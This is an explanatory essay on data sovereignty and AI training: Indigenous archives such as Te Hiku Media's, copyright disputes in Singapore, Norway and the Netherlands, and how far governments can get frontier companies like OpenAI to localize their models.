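Indigenous communities often do not hold the copyright in material from their own heritage. Local Contexts, an organization that works with communities on their heritage, began developing licences for them in 2008, but its *TK Licenses* explains that their immediate concern turned out to be material they did not hold the copyright in. Many now use its digital labels, which tell users how a community wants them to treat an item. The Passamaquoddy, a people of northeastern North America, have put such labels on recordings from 1890 in the Library of Congress. The labels help institutions that want to follow a community's wishes, but they have no legal force.

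Even a binding licence is of little use if nobody notices a breach. *Terms of Care* (Choksi, Huda and colleagues, 2026) found the same concern among disability organizations that wrote licences for their own image collections. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project could demand that AI repositories delete its material because it knew the repositories had it. If a company trained a closed model on an interview from Te Hiku's archive, Te Hiku would have trouble finding out, since the model might never repeat a recognizable sentence.

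### What frontier models learned without permission

Te Hiku kept its recordings from the large AI companies, but the companies' models learned te reo Māori anyway. Taiuru (2025), in *AI and data governance*, judged that generative AI is "very good at reo Māori", though with its own dialect. The University of Waikato report treats this skill as a critical loss of sovereignty. It argues that when companies' models learn, reproduce and distribute an Indigenous language without Indigenous oversight, the companies displace the authority of the people who protected it.

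The report's experiments cover models up to mid-2024 that the team could run locally, not frontier chatbots. Most of these models did badly. A version of Llama 2 that the researchers had fine-tuned, partly on machine-translated Māori, generated the claim that the governments of India and Asia had signed the Treaty of Waitangi. When asked about traditional canoe navigation, the smaller Llama 3 model repeated one word dozens of times.

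Speech recognition was much better. OpenAI's Whisper transcribed Māori so well that the researchers saw no need to fine-tune it. It also processed long recordings, including 24 minutes of a Māori television programme, in less time than they take to play.

The report's data sources show how a company could train a model on te reo Māori without asking Te Hiku. They include Māori Wikipedia, government documents, university theses, a Bible translation, old newspapers and parliamentary debates. Te Hiku itself hosts a collection of those debates. With so much Māori text available elsewhere, no licence on the radio archive could have kept te reo out of AI models.

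Whether this amounts to a loss of sovereignty depends on what the people claim to control. In slides, Taiuru notes that te reo is an official language and "can't be stolen or colonised". Te Hiku still controls its interviews with elders, including any private or sacred knowledge in them, even if a chatbot can write fluent Māori. But companies could gain influence over how people use the language. Learners who practise with a chatbot every day and speak to an elder twice a year may adopt the chatbot's dialect.

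Older machine-made Māori could be easy to recognize. The Waikato team trained a small model to tell authentic Māori text from Google Translate's translations of English, and it was right about 98% of the time, though it tended to label short sentences as translations. Current chatbots may write more naturally, but a dialect that sounds right to a beginner could still replace the expressions particular to the far north, which Te Hiku has spent years tagging and explaining in its recordings.

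### Withhold the data or supply it?

A people whose language is already in AI models still has to decide what to do with its archives. If it withholds them, it keeps its authority over the material and can prevent uses such as surveillance, but models' descriptions of the people will be based on outsiders' texts. Withholding can also hurt the people themselves. According to Te Hiku's history, communities sometimes protect knowledge so closely that it no longer reaches their own members. In the five tribes that own Te Hiku, 84% of members live outside the far north and depend on some form of remote access.

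If a tribe supplies its archives, models may describe its people more accurately and use its expressions correctly. At ordinary speaking speed, 1,000 hours of speech contain roughly nine million words, which could be a large share of all the material that exists in the far north's dialect of Māori. In return, the tribe would give up most of its control over how the archives are used. A company sells the same model to schools, advertisers and police forces, and it can't remove the recordings from the model when a tribe objects to one of these customers.

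The people's bargaining position also gets worse over time. In 2018, a company that wanted to offer Māori speech recognition had good reason to accept Te Hiku's terms. A company whose model already handles te reo needs the archive less, so it has less reason to pay or to accept limits on use. If the people wait for better terms, they may therefore lose the chance to set any.

As a compromise, Te Hiku's API lets others use its models without giving them the recordings the models were trained on. A tribe could also offer a company only material it has already made public, or ask elders to judge a chatbot's answers without handing over its archive.

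Te Hiku's mission is to nurture and spread the language of its homelands, under the control of the people who live there, so its supporters can also reject the assumption that it should be trying to improve frontier models. "Our grandmothers dreamed of hearing our language on the airwaves," its leader, Peter-Lucas Jones, said in Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*. A small tool can be enough for this mission. Rongo, for example, runs on the learner's own device. A learner checking her pronunciation doesn't need a model that can also write software, and neither does a family looking for the interview in which a great-uncle talks about fishing.

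This reply is convincing about the aim, but it doesn't show that a community has to build every tool itself. The Waikato team ran Whisper on its own machines, so its recordings never had to leave the campus. A tribe could do the same today without training a model. Te Hiku didn't have that option in 2018, because OpenAI only released Whisper in 2022. A tribe that relies on Whisper depends on foreign companies to keep publishing such models. Building its own tools also gave Te Hiku skilled staff and a platform that other Māori broadcasters can use.

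This reply leaves the condition of use in place for expressed values. A young Māori woman may practise her vowels with Rongo and then ask ChatGPT whether to leave her family's land for a job in Sydney. Te Hiku has no tool she could ask instead.

### Better speech tools, unchanged values

Developers can measure directly whether community data has improved a speech tool. The usual measure is the word error rate:

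word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words actually spoken

Rajab and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's MMS speech model on less than eight hours of the isiXhosa recordings, and its word error rate fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. The test used only 40 minutes of recordings from two people, so the improvement could be larger or smaller for other speakers.

A better transcription tool doesn't express different values. If an elder disapproves of a marriage, the tool should write down what she said, whatever its developers think of the marriage. A chatbot trained on the isiXhosa recordings would also learn little about what isiXhosa speakers believe, because the people recorded were reading aloud from a South African government magazine.

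Te Hiku's interviews with elders must contain many judgements about family, land and duty. But Te Hiku uses this archive to build speech and language tools, and its licences forbid others from using those tools to assemble Māori training data. The terms that protect Māori authority therefore also prevent the archive from influencing what ChatGPT tells a Māori teenager about leaving home. To influence such advice, Te Hiku would have to give up some control or train its own chatbot.

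There is little evidence that Indigenous data changes the values a model expresses. The experiments with WildChat and Alpaca suggest that a community seeking this change should write example answers, since a small archive has little influence in pretraining. The community would also need to judge the results, and a project in India shows what this work can involve. Tattle, a civic technology group, brought together 23 Hindi speakers, including social workers, journalists and psychologists, for six 90-minute online workshops. They wrote prompts for a planned set of 2,000 that tests how models handle hate and sex-related crimes. Many of them belonged to or worked closely with marginalized communities, and they knew forms of abuse related to caste or religion that a translated English test would probably miss.

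*Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) found that Tattle had yet to settle what rights contributors should keep over the prompts they wrote to test AI models. These contributors were not an Indigenous people making a claim over their data, and a test changes a model's answers only if its developer acts on the results. A Māori group that wrote example answers for a frontier AI company would need to agree on such rights before handing anything over, because it could not withdraw the answers from a finished model.

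## How do licensing disputes change what models learn from?

Te Hiku Media could turn AI companies away because it held the recordings they wanted. Novelists and newspapers rely mostly on copyright, which some in Singapore invoked against a government programme.

On 28 March 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a state agency, surveyed local writers about using their work to train a planned national model. It argued that existing models "may not fully represent our local language and context", as Lim reported in *Singaporean writers object to IMDA using their works* (2024). Asia IP's *Singaporean writers reject use of their works to train LLM* (2024) sums up the writers' answer as a firm "No". The reported objections came from a few authors and publishers, so it is unclear how many others would have agreed on better terms.

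The fullest list of complaints is in *IMDA Must Uphold Authors’ and Publishers’ Intellectual Property Rights*, by Singapore Unbound, a literary organization based in New York. The survey never acknowledged that writers or their publishers owned the works, promised no payment, and at first allowed only ten days for replies. Singapore Unbound demanded published rates, proper contracts, a right to opt out, and the same treatment for writers elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Ally Chua, a Singaporean author, told Lim that the survey treated the use of writers' work as already decided.

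In May, the MP Usha Chandradas asked whether the government would pay contributors. The communications ministry replied that researchers had so far used open government publications and records, plus material from partners who required no payment (MCI, 2024). It promised further consultation but did not commit to paying contributors.

The ministry gave no quantities, but official records are a poor substitute for literature in a model meant to understand local culture. For example, the records explain who may buy a public flat, while novels are more likely to describe what it is like to share one with in-laws.

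The government and the writers both had reasonable claims. A model trained on no Singaporean literature may misrepresent millions of people who never wrote a book, and the government can say it acts for them. The writers can reply that a government's duty to represent a culture doesn't give it ownership of their work. Singapore Unbound calls that work "the living tissue of our societies". This supports the writers' demand for respect, but it also helps the government's case by implying that other Singaporeans have a stake in the work. Copyright lets a novelist refuse the use of her work or charge for it, but doesn't make her a representative of Singaporean values.

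George Hwang, a Singaporean lawyer, told Asia IP that the legal exception for government use would not let the government use the books without permission. A separate 2021 exception allows computers to analyse copyrighted works if the user has lawful access to them. The government set out its reading of that exception in MinLaw and IPOS's *Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime* (2026), which ran from 26 August to 22 October. On this reading, the exception covers training generative AI, including for profit, and any contract term that tries to exclude it is void. Developers may also ignore robots.txt, the file that lists what a website's owner does not want automated crawlers to copy.

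Copyright owners can still put their work behind a paywall. But a Singaporean poet who publishes freely online has no legal way to keep her poems out of a model's training data, whether a ministry or a foreign company is training it.

### What opt-outs remove

European Union law gives owners more power. Developers may mine any text they can lawfully access unless its owner opts out. The Swiss team that built Apertus applied opt-outs more strictly than most. Developers who respect robots.txt usually check it only when they copy a page, so a newspaper that blocks crawlers today may still have years of articles in older collections.

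Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that the Apertus team removed text from websites that block AI crawlers, including text collected as far back as 2013. The team selected the million English websites and the million websites in other languages that contributed the most text, then downloaded every robots.txt file it could reach in January 2025. If a site blocked AI crawlers, the team removed all its text from the collection. If the team could not find a file, it kept the text. This removed an estimated 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest.

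Suppose the mix had been 60% English before this step. The non-English share afterwards would be

0.40 × 0.96 / (0.60 × 0.92 + 0.40 × 0.96) ≈ 41%

This is only an illustration, because 60/40 is the final mix, which the developers could adjust by sampling more or less of each source. Still, it suggests that respecting opt-outs barely changed the balance between languages.

The effect on particular kinds of text could be much larger. If 40 of a language's 1,000 pages in the collection come from newspapers, a 4% loss could remove all of its journalism. Publishers who sell their writing have good reason to block crawlers, while shops and tourist boards usually want to reach as many readers as possible, including crawlers. A corpus that respects opt-outs may therefore keep plenty of Norwegian or Thai text but lose much of the best-edited writing in those languages.

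### What Norwegian books and newspapers added

A Norwegian project measured how much such writing contributes to a model's performance. In late 2023, organizations representing Norwegian publishers asked the government for compensation if AI developers used their works. The culture ministry asked the National Library to collect evidence, and the library formed a project called Mímir with two universities. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*.

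The library was unusually well placed to do this because publishers must deposit their works there, and it has digitized almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. With the owners' consent, the researchers built two collections. The base collection had 40 billion words from the web, government documents and other sources, but excluded the books and newspapers that publishers control. The extended collection added those, along with extra foreign text to keep the languages in proportion, for a total of 82 billion words.

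They trained one 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on each collection, for the same number of steps. They then trained the base model for 10,000 more steps on different selections of the publishers' text and tested the resulting models on 28 Norwegian language tasks. The table shows five of the nine selections.

| Text added to the base model | Words (billions) | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
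| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20.3 | +6.5% |
| Newspapers | 9.0 | +6.4% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22.4 | +5.5% |
| Nonfiction books | 12.4 | +3.2% |
| Fiction | 5.3 | −1.4% |

The model trained on the extended collection from the start gained 6.7%, only slightly more than the one given only newspapers. Some of the gains in the table may come from the 10,000 extra training steps, which the base model didn't get, rather than from the text. Comparisons between the rows are safer, and they favour newspapers.

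The researchers also repeated the main comparison starting from Mistral 7B, a model trained mostly on English. This time the publishers' text made very little difference. One possible reason is that a model already trained on so much text gains little from more. Another is that its training data may already have included similar material, which outsiders can't check. Fine-tuning on about 5,000 Norwegian instructions also narrowed the gap between the base and extended models. Governments that adapt foreign models may therefore pay for text that barely improves the result.

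The low score for fiction is a poor measure of its cultural value. The tasks included summarizing, translating, judging whether a review was positive, and placing commas. One tested for social bias, but none compared a model's advice with what Norwegians would say. A novel about a failing marriage in Bergen could teach a model a good deal about how Norwegians judge adultery without improving its scores on these tasks. De la Rosa and colleagues themselves call for tests of creative writing and plot comprehension, but a compensation scheme built on their present tests would pay novelists nothing.

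When the team shared its findings, some owners decided that their existing agreements did not allow the team to publish the models. The team removed about a billion words of newspaper text from the base collection and trained replacement models, which did equally well.

### Norway pays its newspapers

The National Library of Norway signed a deal on 19 December 2025 with Kopinor, which licenses works for Norwegian authors and publishers. According to Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026), the library pays 45 million kroner a year to train models on newspaper text that is at least a year old. It may give away the finished models, but not the text. The library's *NB-License* (2026) prohibits users from running services that replace the newspapers.

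Owners can withdraw their works from future training, but models already released stay as they are. The library foresaw that withdrawals could distort the corpus. The contract depends on the remaining text being representative in volume, language, genre and period, and either side may end or renegotiate the deal if a condition like this fails.

In May 2026 the National Library of Norway released Borealis, a family of models adapted from Google's Gemma 3. The library reported that the versions with licensed text differed from the others only by about 10,000 exercises in writing headlines and introductions, and did slightly better on some measures (National Library of Norway, 2026). Borealis 2, released in August, was the first to use the newspapers in pretraining as well, according to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*.

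According to the library's word counts in NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, newspapers licensed under the deal supplied 3.5 billion of the 35.9 billion words in this model's training text, or about 10%, before the developers repeated any text. They supplied 29% of the text in Nynorsk, the less common of Norway's two written standards. But scanned books came to only 0.37 billion words, about 2% of what the Mímir researchers had used, because talks over books were still going on in 2026, according to Kopinor's *Årsmelding 2025* (2026).

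The licensed newspapers also contained only about 82,000 words in Sámi languages, roughly the length of one novel, although the contract's preamble promises models based on Norwegian and Sámi language, history and culture. The deal with the national press did little for the Sámi, an Indigenous people, and most of the Sámi text came from elsewhere.

Kopinor paid out the first 45 million kroner in September. In October its open complaint to the culture minister, Lubna Jaffery, *Halvgjort er ikke velgjort, Lubna!* (2026), asked how the government could abruptly stop its most important AI project for Norwegian language and understanding of society. Licensed access therefore depends on both each year's budget and the owners' consent.

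### A Dutch model that uses only what it may

GPT-NL, the Dutch national model, is trained only on public-domain, openly licensed and public-sector text, and on works whose owners have agreed to their use. Its developers, led by the research organization TNO, leave out the open web and Wikipedia, although EU law would let them use much of both.

In July 2025 the main Dutch news publishers agreed to open their archives for training GPT-NL, a Dutch language model. TNO's *Large dataset news organizations for Dutch AI language model GPT-NL* (2025) reports that the agreement covers more than 30 titles and the news agency ANP, and predicts that their text will double the model's high-quality Dutch data. KB, the Dutch national library, supplies royalty-free texts. It argues that commercial models may have learned largely from English or translated text.

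The publishers receive no money in advance. They share half of the licence revenue, which could be very little if few customers want the model, and the Dutch authors' union says it is unclear whether the journalists will get any of it. A publisher may leave, but the developers can't retrain the model each time one does. Publishers who leave keep receiving compensation until the next version comes out, according to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026).

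GPT-NL's results so far are poor. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* compares it with the smaller Apertus model on four Dutch tests of factual knowledge, summarizing, reading and grammar. Apertus won all four, though its developers had not trained it specifically for Dutch. On factual knowledge, GPT-NL scored barely above random guessing.

Apertus was also trained on far more text, and the models differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of consent. The GPT-NL scores are also provisional, because the developers had not yet fine-tuned it to follow instructions. Even with a generous allowance for this, a serious problem remains, because newspapers cover a narrower range of subjects and styles than the web, and a model trained from scratch can learn only from its training text.

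### How frontier companies get their text

Frontier companies have taken much of their text without first settling whether they could use it. In July 2026, Teknisk Ukeblad's *Norske bøker brukt til å trene KI* reported that researchers had found books by 27 Norwegian authors in Books3, a dataset that Meta used to train Llama. Nearly all the books were fiction, and they included works by Jo Nesbø and 21 of the 47 volumes in a popular fantasy series by Margit Sandemo. An American company therefore used Norwegian novels without asking, while Norway's national library negotiated over books and trained mainly on web pages and newspapers.

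Courts have sometimes sided with developers. In *Kadrey v Meta*, a US court accepted Meta's training on authors' books as fair use, partly because, according to MinLaw and IPOS, Meta had kept its model from reproducing more than 50 tokens of the claimants' books. Other companies have settled, including Anthropic, which agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies, or about $3,000 per book. A settlement of this kind pays for past copying and leaves the trained models in place.

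Some companies now buy access in advance. HarperCollins invited its authors to license their books to an AI company, and one author reported an offer of $2,500 per book for three years (Peters, 2024, *HarperCollins is asking authors to license their books for AI training*). The buyer was reportedly Microsoft, which wanted nonfiction (Roth, 2024, *Microsoft is the mystery AI company licensing HarperCollins books, says Bloomberg*). Nonfiction also did better in the Norwegian tests.

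Norway pays much less per word. Its annual fee, divided by the 3.5 billion words in Borealis 2, comes to about 1,270 kroner a year for a text of 100,000 words, or some $380 over three years at ten kroner to the dollar. The comparison is rough, since old news articles and current books are different goods, but it suggests that a frontier company could easily outbid a national library for the works it wants most.

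### Paying authors without asking them

A compulsory licence would end these negotiations by letting developers use published works for a fee set by law. An Indian government committee proposed one in December 2025. Under its plan, developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, owners could not refuse, and a central body would collect royalties from companies that earned money from their models.

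A Wolters Kluwer article makes a similar case for Europe, proposing a levy on the revenue from all commercial models trained on public information, in place of the present right to opt out. GPT-NL's publishers can share only in that model's revenue, but a levy would apply to the large companies that would never sign such a contract. It could also support libraries, open platforms and freelance writers who are too small to negotiate.

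A levy would make corpora more complete, because a country's newspapers could no longer disappear from them. It would satisfy authors whose main complaint is about money, but not Singapore Unbound, which also demanded a right to stay out. It would not give national models an advantage, since foreign companies would get the same Norwegian or Dutch text. Norway's deal at least gives the national library archives that a foreign crawler may not reach.

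### Less local text, or different local text?

Strict compliance doesn't always leave a national model with less local text than its foreign rivals. GPT-NL probably has less because it excludes most of the Dutch web, but compliance removed only a few per cent of Apertus's data. Borealis 2 may even have more Norwegian journalism than any foreign model, though frontier companies rarely disclose enough about their training data to check. The clearest shortage is in books, relative to what national libraries hold. Books3 contained works by 27 Norwegian authors, while the Mímir researchers used nearly half a million digitized books.

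Adapting an existing model also blurs the difference between a compliant model and its rivals. Norway's contract states that global companies built their AI largely on unlawful use of copyrighted works, but one of its clauses does not cover the earlier pretraining of the library's base models. Borealis 2 starts from Google's Gemma 4. The library has permission to use the newspapers it added, but it can't promise that Google had permission for everything it used.

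No study discussed here shows that licensed text changes the values a model expresses. Mímir tested skills, and the GPT-NL comparison tested knowledge and language. NTNU's *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* assumes that models mirror the cultures whose text they learn from, and the state-media experiment with Llama makes an effect on values plausible, at least for political questions.

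Researchers could start with the first Borealis models, which come in matching versions trained with and without newspaper exercises. They could ask both versions for advice on the same family disputes and have Norwegians judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them. But headline-writing exercises probably contain too few value judgements to affect the answers, so a better test would compare Borealis 2 with a copy trained without the newspapers.

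A country that wants to shape a model's values may do better to buy example answers than archives. Norway's annual fee would pay for 90,000 carefully written answers at 500 kroner each. Three years' fees would buy slightly more examples than WildChat contains, and WildChat's examples were enough to change Llama's stances. Some of Singapore's writers might also prefer this arrangement, because it would pay them for new work without using their novels.

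## Do frontier companies change their models in response?

Even if a country paid its writers for tens of thousands of good example answers, most people there might keep asking ChatGPT for advice. The known users of national models are mostly institutions. Claims to sovereignty could still affect everyone else if they led frontier companies to change the models people already use.

### What OpenAI offers governments

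In May 2025, OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme for governments that want their own version of its technology. The company offered help with building data centres, a joint fund for start-ups and a customized ChatGPT for citizens (OpenAI, 2025). In return, partner countries would invest in Stargate, the company's project to build AI infrastructure. OpenAI wanted ten partnerships in the first phase.

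OpenAI promised that the customized ChatGPT would be "of, by, and for the needs of each particular country". It also promised to spread "democratic AI", which it defines to include preventing governments from using AI to amass control. Both promises are easy to keep where the government and the public want the same things. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* noted that people disagree about what democratic AI means, and that it was unclear how far OpenAI would customize ChatGPT.

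In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026), OpenAI said it was testing a localized ChatGPT with students in Estonia, using local curricula and teaching methods, and exploring pilots in other countries. The company argues that most countries can't build a frontier model and have to adapt the best one available. The announcement includes no results from Estonia, so it is unclear how much ChatGPT's answers to these students differ from those it gives elsewhere.

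In every deployment, OpenAI forbids using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life. For products it offers directly to consumers, such as the ordinary ChatGPT, it also promises that localization won't change "the substance or balance of facts" in an answer, though it may change the language or tone. If the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, it must tell the user in each affected answer what kind of information is missing and why.

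The rule about facts is harder to apply than it looks. An Estonian history course probably spends far more time on the Soviet deportations of 1941 and 1949 than an American one. A chatbot that follows the Estonian course will give those events more weight, and a Russian-speaking family in Narva might call that a change in the balance of facts. Their child's teacher could answer that the American version was never balanced.

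The rule also doesn't settle how to handle personal advice. Whether to lend your savings to a brother isn't a question of fact, and "yes, he's family" differs from "only with a written contract" in more than tone. OpenAI wants localized AI to reflect "cultural norms and values", but doesn't explain whether ChatGPT may give different advice in Tallinn and in Amman.

### How much a government can override

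The answer partly depends on how the government uses the model. OpenAI's behaviour charter, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority, and higher-level instructions override lower-level ones. The table follows the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025).

| Level | Who sets the instructions | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec | Pass laws, since the model should avoid breaking them |
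| System | OpenAI, which can vary them by product or type of user | Ask OpenAI for instructions specific to its country |
| Developer | Customers who build services on the model | Write its own instructions, if it is the customer |
| User | The person in the conversation | Nothing directly, though citizens can ask for a local point of view |
| Guideline | OpenAI, as weak defaults | Provide context that overrides the default |

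A ministry that builds a benefits chatbot on OpenAI's model counts as a developer, and OpenAI gives developers broad latitude. It encourages but doesn't require them to keep the promises it makes to consumers. The same goes for organizations that manage ChatGPT subscriptions for their members. OpenAI notes that people can always use its consumer products instead, but that is little help to someone who has to use the ministry's chatbot to claim a benefit.

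The consumer promises also have an exception. Localization may not override the Spec's binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". A government that can't persuade OpenAI to drop a subject could therefore ban the subject by law, although ChatGPT would have to disclose the omission.

### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI can rewrite the Spec whenever it likes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision on 18 August 2026, and a larger one followed on 29 October. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with the previous one and found the red-line principles unchanged and the ranking of instructions fundamentally the same. The red-line principles include the limit on localization, the legal exception and the commitment to be open about changes, so the basis for the February policy remains. Mowshowitz did notice more emphasis at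 the root level on obeying applicable laws, which may help governments that legislate.

For ordinary advice, a new default may matter more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI now wants its models to follow relevant social norms. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. This default doesn't depend on an agreement with any government, so ChatGPT could start to take account of what families in Amman expect of an eldest son even though Jordan's government never asked for this.

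Someone still has to decide which norms are relevant. If a Jordanian student in Berlin asks about moving in with her boyfriend, the relevant norms could be those of her parents, her friends or her landlord. The revised Spec also tells the model to use earlier conversations and other context to work out what a person wants, without privately deciding what they "really" want. For someone who disagrees with the majority in their home country, this is better than a national default, because the model would adapt to the person rather than to their nationality.

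Only testing can show whether the new text has changed any answers. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) notes OpenAI's admission that the models in its products do not yet fully reflect the Spec. One test would be to repeat Wedgwood and colleagues' experiment, in which telling GPT-5.4 the user's country brought its answers only 0.007 closer to local opinion. If a newer model gives real weight to local norms, the shift should be much larger.

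### The reported ChatGPT for the UAE

On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, Semafor reported that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). It would be fluent in the local dialect of Arabic and might come with content restrictions. According to someone involved in the work, the Emirati side wanted the chatbot's answers to follow the monarchy's political line. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE president's brother and the government's national security adviser.

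That claim comes from one unnamed person describing what one side wanted. Three days later, eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market* (2026) stated the claim more firmly, calling the political line "a key goal" and citing Semafor.

OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the special version was for the UAE government to use. They said the company would keep offering the global ChatGPT in the country, restrict it only where Emirati law prohibits content, and tell users when it did so. OpenAI's localization policy doesn't mention the UAE. The two sides were still negotiating the details in February, so Albergotti's story doesn't show that OpenAI agreed to the political line.

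OpenAI could probably build such a model. It would train the existing ChatGPT further, since training a new one would cost too much. Waight and colleagues made Llama 2 more favourable to Beijing by training it further on only 6,400 documents from Chinese state media.

OpenAI's rules might not prevent it either. If only officials use the model, the consumer promises probably don't cover it. OpenAI also pledged in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use system messages (standing instructions to a model) to compromise objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. That pledge is also about consumer products, and it concerns instructions, whereas the UAE's version would involve further training. The red lines against manipulation and persecution would still apply. They would clearly rule out a chatbot that helps the police find dissidents, but it is less clear whether they would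 rule out one that drafts flattering speeches about the ruling family.

Disclosure works better when a subject is banned than when a model is trained to follow a political line. ChatGPT can tell a user that the law prevents it from discussing something. But if further training makes every answer slightly more favorable to the government, it has no specific omission to disclose.

### The ruler or the public?

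If OpenAI refuses to adopt the UAE government's political line, an American company is overruling a government about its own chatbot, which is the kind of foreign control that data sovereignty is supposed to end. If OpenAI accepts, the government gains control, but the public may not be any better represented. The UAE's rulers don't have to win competitive elections, and most of the country's residents are foreign nationals. A Filipino nurse in Dubai, for example, may not share the monarchy's politics or the values of Emirati families.

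A defender of the UAE could reply that every government decides what its staff may say in its name, and that a chatbot for officials is no different. This is convincing as long as only officials use the chatbot, but much less so if the same model answers residents' questions about their visas or helps their children with history homework.

A model can still be biased if its developer refuses to adapt it. GPT-5.5 already tends to be more favorable to those in power when it answers in the language of a country without a free press, perhaps because of the state media in its training data.

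A refusal by OpenAI might not protect residents from a government chatbot either. The UAE has backed its own models, including Falcon, which *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists among national efforts. A government that OpenAI turns away can train an open model to follow whatever political line it wants. Albergotti points out that residents could also get around the censorship by running open models on their own devices.

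OpenAI could try to adapt a chatbot's dialect, manners and everyday advice to a country but leave politics alone. That would help with questions about wedding gifts or how to address an older colleague. Custom is harder to separate from politics when the question is about divorce, inheritance or a daughter's choice of husband, because many governments regulate these and some citizens are campaigning to change the law. A chatbot that treats the existing rules as local culture would be taking the government's side, even if it didn't mention politics.

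### What gives a state bargaining power

A state can put pressure on a frontier company by offering it money, by making laws or by threatening to use another model.

The UAE has a lot to offer OpenAI. MGX, an investment firm backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025 in a sale that valued the company at $500 billion. When Albergotti wrote, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was trying to raise another $50 billion, and the first phase of a one-gigawatt data centre campus in the Emirates was on schedule to open in 2026. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* lists abundant energy and rapid construction among the country's advantages. Estonia got a pilot without comparable wealth, but it asked for much less, since OpenAI risks little by teaching to a national curriculum.

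Most governments are simply customers. *Buy versus Build an LLM* describes several ways to buy, which leave the customer with different amounts of control.

| Route | What the government gains | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for each request | Quick access with almost no hardware | The company's security and availability |
| Renting or licensing a dedicated copy | A version that doesn't change unexpectedly, sometimes in an approved cloud | The company's training decisions |
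| Connecting a bought model to its own documents | Answers based on local files that stay under its control | The model's judgement in reading them |
| Licensing a base model and training it further | Control over the later stages of training | The company's pretraining |
| Forming a joint venture | Local hosting and some oversight | The partner's technology |

France and Germany chose a joint venture in November 2025, with the French company Mistral and the German software firm SAP. A board of European nationals oversees the venture. SkillsFuture Singapore, a training agency, connects a model to a private database to analyse 30,000 customer cases each quarter. This makes the analysis 62.5 times faster without sending any citizen's data to the model's maker.

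None of these routes requires the company to change the model it sells to everyone else. A government could get everything it wants in its own copy while citizens who use ChatGPT at home get the same answers as before. The US government may be an exception, since companies have a reason to build one model for everybody that meets its neutrality rules. Outsiders have trouble finding out what governments ask for, because the details of contracts like Australia's 12-month agreement with OpenAI are often secret.

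Laws can change the version of a model that the public uses. The bans on Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines lasted until xAI restricted its sexualized images. Grok had caused an outcry in other countries as well, so the bans weren't the only pressure on xAI. Still, three governments got the change they wanted from a frontier company without needing a national model. But a regulator can easily check whether Grok still produces sexualized images, and would have much more trouble writing a law about how Grok should advise a man whose father wants him to take over the family shop.

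The US government also has a say in these negotiations. OpenAI coordinates its programme for countries with the government, and Axios noted that US export controls help determine where the company can deploy its technology. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that a foreign government can't rely solely on its agreement with the company.

### When a threat to switch is credible

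A national model could influence a frontier company even if few people use it, as long as the company believes that the government might switch. Suppose a ministry gets work worth 100 from a frontier model and pays 40 for it, for a net gain of 60. A national model that does work worth 60 and costs 30 would give the ministry a net gain of only 30, so the company can ignore a threat to switch. Now suppose a Chinese model that anyone can download does work worth 85 and costs 15 to run. Switching would raise the ministry's net gain from 60 to 70, so the company has to respond.

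The company could adapt its model to local values. If that raised the value of the work to 120, the ministry's net gain would be 80 and it would stay. The company could also keep the ministry by cutting its price by slightly more than 10. If the price cut costs the company less than the adaptation, the ministry gets a discount on a model with the same values as before.

Alternatives are becoming easier to find. In September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, introduced an Arabic model built by the Chinese developer MiniMax. Gordon (2026), in *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice*, reports that Votee AI in Hong Kong trained a Cantonese model for around $250,000. Votee's founder, Pak-Sun Ting, argues that governments don't need the most powerful models. He has a commercial interest in that claim, but he is probably right about routine paperwork.

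Gordon suggests that sovereignty in AI may be more about choice than control. Choice helps a government with price and continuity of service. It helps less with values, because customers can't avoid a model's lean by switching to a competitor that shares it, and researchers have found the American models' lean in Chinese models too. A Saudi ministry that switched from OpenAI to MiniMax might get much the same advice about marriage, even if the Arabic was better, the bill was lower and the forbidden subjects were different.

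A national model that clearly matched its own public's values better than OpenAI's models do would give OpenAI a reason to compete on values. The national models researchers have tested so far don't, so their main bargaining value is as insurance against losing access or a price rise.

### Has any of this changed a frontier model?

The UAE had spent years on its own Arabic models before OpenAI started work on a version of ChatGPT for the country. OpenAI may have concluded from those models that it could lose an important partner. The UAE may also have concluded from them that it couldn't build a frontier model and needed OpenAI's help. Albergotti leans towards the second explanation, since he describes frontier models as out of reach for every country except the United States and China. OpenAI says it does localization work because governments ask for it, and doesn't mention competition from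 national models.

Te Hiku Media refused to share its recordings, but frontier models still learned te reo Māori. The Singaporean writers were refusing a request from their own government, so they put no direct pressure on OpenAI or Google. Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors did not change its models.

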